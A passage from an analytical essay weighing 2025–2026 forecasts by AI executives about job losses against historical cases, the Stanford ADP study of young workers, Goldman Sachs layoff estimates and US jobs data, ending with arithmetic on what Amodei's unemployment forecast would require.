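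In June 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, as the latest AI leader to walk back comments about automating white-collar work. He now said that AI would automate mundane tasks but not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026). On October 6 he cited Acemoglu's estimate that AI would replace only about 5% of human work over ten years, according to *10年内仅5%* (新浪网, 2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina.

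This puts Suleyman close to the patient camp, six months after Tawil listed him among the alarmed. It is odd for someone who sells AI to adopt this estimate, because Acemoglu also thinks that neither theory nor data support forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains, and many of Microsoft's customers buy AI in the hope of such gains.

The share of chief executives who expected AI investment to lead to large job cuts fell from 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026, according to EY-Parthenon surveys reported by 凤凰网科技. Amodei has softened his tone too, but he wrote in June that lasting job losses were still possible. His co-founder Chris Olah said in May that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Elon Musk, whom Tawil also lists among the alarmed,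 still expects machines to do most of the work, though he now says that work will become optional, like a hobby.

### Forecasts and staffing

Meta began laying off about 8,000 people in May 2026, shortly before Zuckerberg talked about AI creating jobs. The company had projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can offset the cost of AI, and that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any cut. Even if each employee cost Meta $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save only $4 billion, about 3% of the planned spending. But if Meta cut the jobs to save money, AI didn't necessarily take over the work of the people who left.

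Amazon's position is less clear. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. In February 2026 he spoke to CNBC about AI's potential to create jobs. Amazon has also cut 16,000 jobs, and says it did so to flatten the organization and renew its culture, not because of AI. Yet Claims Journal lists Amazon among companies that have announced that AI is replacing some of their jobs. The list also includes Commonwealth Bank, which hosted Altman's speech.

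Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of US white-collar workers. But Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because automated tools still needed people with deep technical knowledge to ensure quality, according to 华尔街见闻. The hiring is a useful example of AI needing human help, but neither a few hundred jobs at Ford nor 8,000 layoffs at Meta can show whether a national forecast is right.

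### Who profits from which forecast?

Andreessen made an early charge of self-interest in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol during Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. Andreessen's bootleggers are heads of AI companies who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He allowed that the Baptists might be sincere and even right. His charge is a reason to be suspicious of some proposals for regulation, but it leaves open whether AI will cause unemployment.

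Huang made a similar claim to CBS in September 2026, saying that AI leaders who stir up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he didn't know what their motives were. He was talking about predictions of the end of the world, not of unemployment (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Earlier that month he had said the industry was using warnings about cybersecurity to create demand for new products, but that doesn't explain forecasts of job losses either.

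Critics point out that Huang was selling something too. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Nvidia can sell more chips the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions it faces. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting what he has a stake in, but also thought he was a genuine optimist. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies, and Lichtenberg argues that public fear of job losses could slow their sales and lead to regulation. He adds that this doesn't make the firm wrong. (Gelsinger's investment firm likewise owns part of Rao's company, as their article discloses.)

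Gates thinks technology executives play down their worries because they are trying to raise "the next trillion dollars." This is secondhand, and he was talking about AI's dangers in general, not only jobs. Autor offers two explanations for the recent change of tone. Executives may have noticed that the labor market hadn't collapsed, and they may have realized that telling people your product will wreck the economy is bad for business. Both explanations could apply to Altman, who changed his forecast while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

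A shared interest in selling AI can't explain why leaders of AI companies disagree about job losses. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with similar products, yet Altman and Olah gave opposite forecasts in the same week. Altman stood to gain from AI's success both when he predicted heavy job losses and after he stopped doing so.

Narrower interests might explain more. A company that claims AI can replace half of an employer's junior staff may attract customers who want to save on wages and investors who want a large market, but it may also frighten voters and regulators. Critics can therefore find a selfish motive for either an alarming or a reassuring forecast, so motives are a poor guide to who is right. Academic economists are divided too. Daniel Susskind, whom Tawil quotes, fears there might not be enough work for everyone who wants it, while Autor is more hopeful.

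## What do history and the job figures show?

Both sides also point to how workers fared when earlier machines arrived and how they have fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Farmers, bookkeepers and travel agents

Farming is the optimists' best historical case. According to George, it employed roughly a third of American workers in the early 20th century, before farm machinery became common, and about 2% by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers went into factories, stores, offices and hospitals.

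Farming is a strong case because it employed so many people. If a third of the workforce could leave one industry without lasting mass unemployment, machines can take over people's work without leaving them idle. But the move took about a century, or roughly three percentage points of the workforce per decade. At that speed, much of the change can happen between generations, as farmers retire and their children choose other work, which would not be possible in five years.

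Farming doesn't support Huang's version of the argument, in which the companies that become more productive also hire more people. Tawil points out that farm productivity grew so much faster than demand that farm employment collapsed. New jobs appeared in other industries, as Andreessen's account predicts. By Tawil's figures, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

George's other cases are much smaller. He writes that after spreadsheet programs arrived, the economy lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. That is a net gain of half a million jobs, but the bookkeepers didn't necessarily become analysts. A 55-year-old bookkeeper may have retired early while a new graduate took an analyst job. The number of analysts may also have grown for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets.

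George's evidence on travel agents comes from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agency payrolls are about half of what they were in 2000, almost certainly because of technology. George argues that the agents who left found other work, citing the share of Americans with jobs, which is about the same as in 2000 after adjusting for aging. But travel agents are such a small group that the national figure would look the same even if none of those who left had ever worked again.

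The agents who stayed seem to have done well. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But the average could have risen partly because lower-paid agents lost their jobs. For example, if half of an agency's agents earn 70% of the private-sector average and half earn 104%, the agency's average is 87%. If the lower-paid half lose their jobs, the average rises to 104% without anyone getting a raise.

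Hand-loom weavers fared much worse. After the mechanized loom spread in the early 19th century, Tawil writes, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply, and many thousands of artisans lost their work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a possible explanation for the difference from economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. When technology takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people may do it, but the experts who remain can earn more. Wages may fall if it takes over the expert parts instead. Online booking probably took over the easy part of a travel agent's work, while the loom replaced the weaver's skill. AI could have either effect, depending on the job.

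These cases show that total employment can survive the near disappearance of an occupation. The figures don't follow individual workers, so they don't show what happened to the people in it. Goldman Sachs economists, who have looked at displaced workers more directly, see signs that AI layoffs are doing the kind of lasting harm that technology did to displaced workers over the past 40 years, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Finding a job takes about five weeks longer, and workers aged 35 and over are suffering most.

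### What companies report about AI

George also cites research on AI itself, and Lichtenberg summarizes four of the studies. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that AI adoption had not yet meaningfully changed total employment. In four surveys used in an Atlanta Fed paper, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. The Yale Budget Lab reported in April 2026 that the labor market looked largely stable.

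Together, these findings are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about displacement. The firms that noticed an effect may be large and so employ far more than a tenth of all workers. Managers may also not count a junior post they never advertised as a job lost to AI. And an equal split between increases and decreases could still leave beginners with fewer jobs if the increases went to experienced staff.

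The evidence has also changed since May, when George quoted a finding of no statistically significant relationship between AI and either unemployment or employment growth. In August, Goldman Sachs described AI's effects on jobs as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). By December, it had found a statistically significant relationship. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that industries that used more AI had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. This is a correlation, and the industries that use AI most, such as computing and publishing, may be struggling for other reasons.

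Goldman, citing a Census Bureau survey, says 25% of US establishments use AI. According to George, 5% of American factories ran their machines on electricity at the turn of the 20th century, and by 1930 electricity supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. If AI is still early on a similar path, stable employment so far is weak evidence of what will happen once most employers use it heavily.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

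George acknowledges that some entry-level jobs have become harder to find, one notable exception to the stable picture. The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Tawil counts as a conditional optimist, and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use records from the payroll company ADP. The latest version of their study follows a fixed set of firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up.

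Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the study's main result:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Occupations exposed to AI employ about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

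The study's first version, from August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%. The November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported 16%. The 19% isn't directly comparable with these earlier figures, because they came from a model that adjusted for events at each firm. By the new, simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

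The 19% also doesn't measure unemployment. Total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a store still counts as employed.

Firms mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before. A count of layoffs would not include this drop in hiring.

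Is AI the cause? Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and don't establish this. Other researchers have suggested rising interest rates, remote work, and the pandemic's effects on education. The Stanford team tested these by comparing the most and least exposed occupations again after adjusting for each one, using firms with records back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
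|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which fits the reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. If the market for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

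Another problem is timing, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to decline in relative terms before ChatGPT existed. The Stanford researchers calculate that the gap has moved by about 30 percentage points since its peak in 2020. The first 13 points reversed the boom, but the other 17 came after exposed occupations had returned to their old position, so a return to normal would not explain them.

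The most serious doubt is probably about the sample, which has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a national survey, it was about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The decline may well be real, but its national size is uncertain.

The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. The study used Anthropic data on whether Claude users hand over whole tasks or work on them with the model. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and much less clearly elsewhere. George says entry-level jobs grew where AI assists workers. The latest results support this only weakly, because the link between assistance and employment is statistically clear for workers over 40 but not for beginners.

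### Radiologists and software engineers

Tawil agrees with Huang that demand for radiologists has grown, but cites this as an example of slow adoption, alongside failed attempts to automate drive-through restaurants. Medical AI often does well in tests and then falls short in real hospitals. If radiologists kept their jobs for that reason, and not because cheaper scans created more work, their example would be poor evidence about the effects of reliable software.

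Huang's claim that the number of software engineers is rising also seems right. George writes that software development jobs have increased since the start of 2025, although he expects job postings to take up to two more years to pass their pre-pandemic level. He thinks it is too early to say whether AI caused the increase.

Beginners are doing less well. In May, George wrote that unemployment among young software engineers had returned to its usual trend. By December, according to Lichtenberg, unemployment among young tech workers had risen and was above the rate for tech workers overall. So companies may be hiring more engineers, as Huang says, while fewer of the jobs go to beginners. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the Stanford study's results, so they don't depend on this one profession.

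### Layoffs and construction jobs

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 160 million workers.

The count could be too high if companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs or, as Meta may have done, cut staff to help pay for AI. It could also be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes, and the Stanford study suggests that most of the effect on young workers came from weaker hiring. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

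Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas are even harder to interpret. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the total, but for only 1,265 in October. The drop probably has more to do with which companies announced cuts and how they chose to explain them than with the technology, which did not become less capable over the summer.

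Optimists can point to a larger number of jobs gained. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in its June report. George argues, perhaps correctly, that this building boom makes AI a net creator of jobs for now.

But subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 doesn't give the number of jobs that AI has created. The layoffs are a running total that includes people who have since found work, while the construction figure is an estimate of the gap at one moment. Goldman measures that gap against construction in general, so builders who moved from houses to data centers could widen it without adding any jobs. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

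### Unemployment and pay

Both sides could cite the November 2026 jobs report. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The loss of 6,000 jobs means very little by itself, because a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the October report in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Over a longer period, payrolls grew slowly. They rose by 885,000 in the year to October, according to the bureau's *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*, or by about 800,000 after later revisions.

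Low unemployment is better evidence against the pessimists, but it has limits too. The rate fell in November partly because people left the labor force, which Rainey says shrank by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, thinks most people who want a job already have one, so employers can't add many. Another, Heather Long, sees a "low hire, low fire" market with few openings. People looking for their first job struggle in such a market, even if those who already have jobs are comfortable.

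Many more new graduates could struggle to find work without much change in the national unemployment rate. In October, about 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed people were looking for their first job. If that number doubled, overall unemployment would rise only from 4.1% to about 4.6%.

Hourly wages also rose more slowly than prices over the year to November, by 3% compared with 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, says the economy is producing more with less. When output per hour grows and the buying power of an hour's pay doesn't, labor's share of national income tends to fall. The drop in buying power counts against Andreessen's claim that technology raises wages, at least over one year. It is weak evidence about jobs, because labor's share can fall while everyone is working, and the high inflation may be unrelated to AI.

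### What Amodei's forecast would require

Amodei's five years end in May 2030. With the labor force at its October 2026 size of 170.7 million, his range for unemployment would mean:

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase since October 2026 | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10.0 million | about 230,000 |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.1 million | about 630,000 |

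Even the lower figure is about twenty times the monthly drag in Goldman's June estimate. Counting people who have given up looking for work doesn't close the gap either. In October, 6 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, and counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 7.4%.

The increase need not come steadily, however. Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers and expects companies to save many of the layoffs for a recession, as they did with earlier automation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Its economists expect the larger effects to begin after 2027, as Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. How much unemployment this would cause depends on how quickly people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones:

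extra unemployed people = workers displaced per year × average years out of work

One in 11 workers is about 15 million people. If they lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took six months to find another, about 750,000 more people would be unemployed at any time, adding less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If they all lost their jobs within two years and each took a year to find another, 7.5 million more people would be unemployed, and the rate would reach about 8.5%. For unemployment to reach the level Amodei forecasts, even more people would have to lose their jobs, or they would have to stay out of work longer.

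The other part of his forecast, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, is less far from being met. The closest available measure is the Stanford gap, although it covers young workers in exposed occupations, who are not quite the same group as entry-level white-collar workers. If the gap kept growing by four percentage points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be less than half even if AI had caused all of it, but the calculation assumes that better AI and wider use won't speed up the decline.
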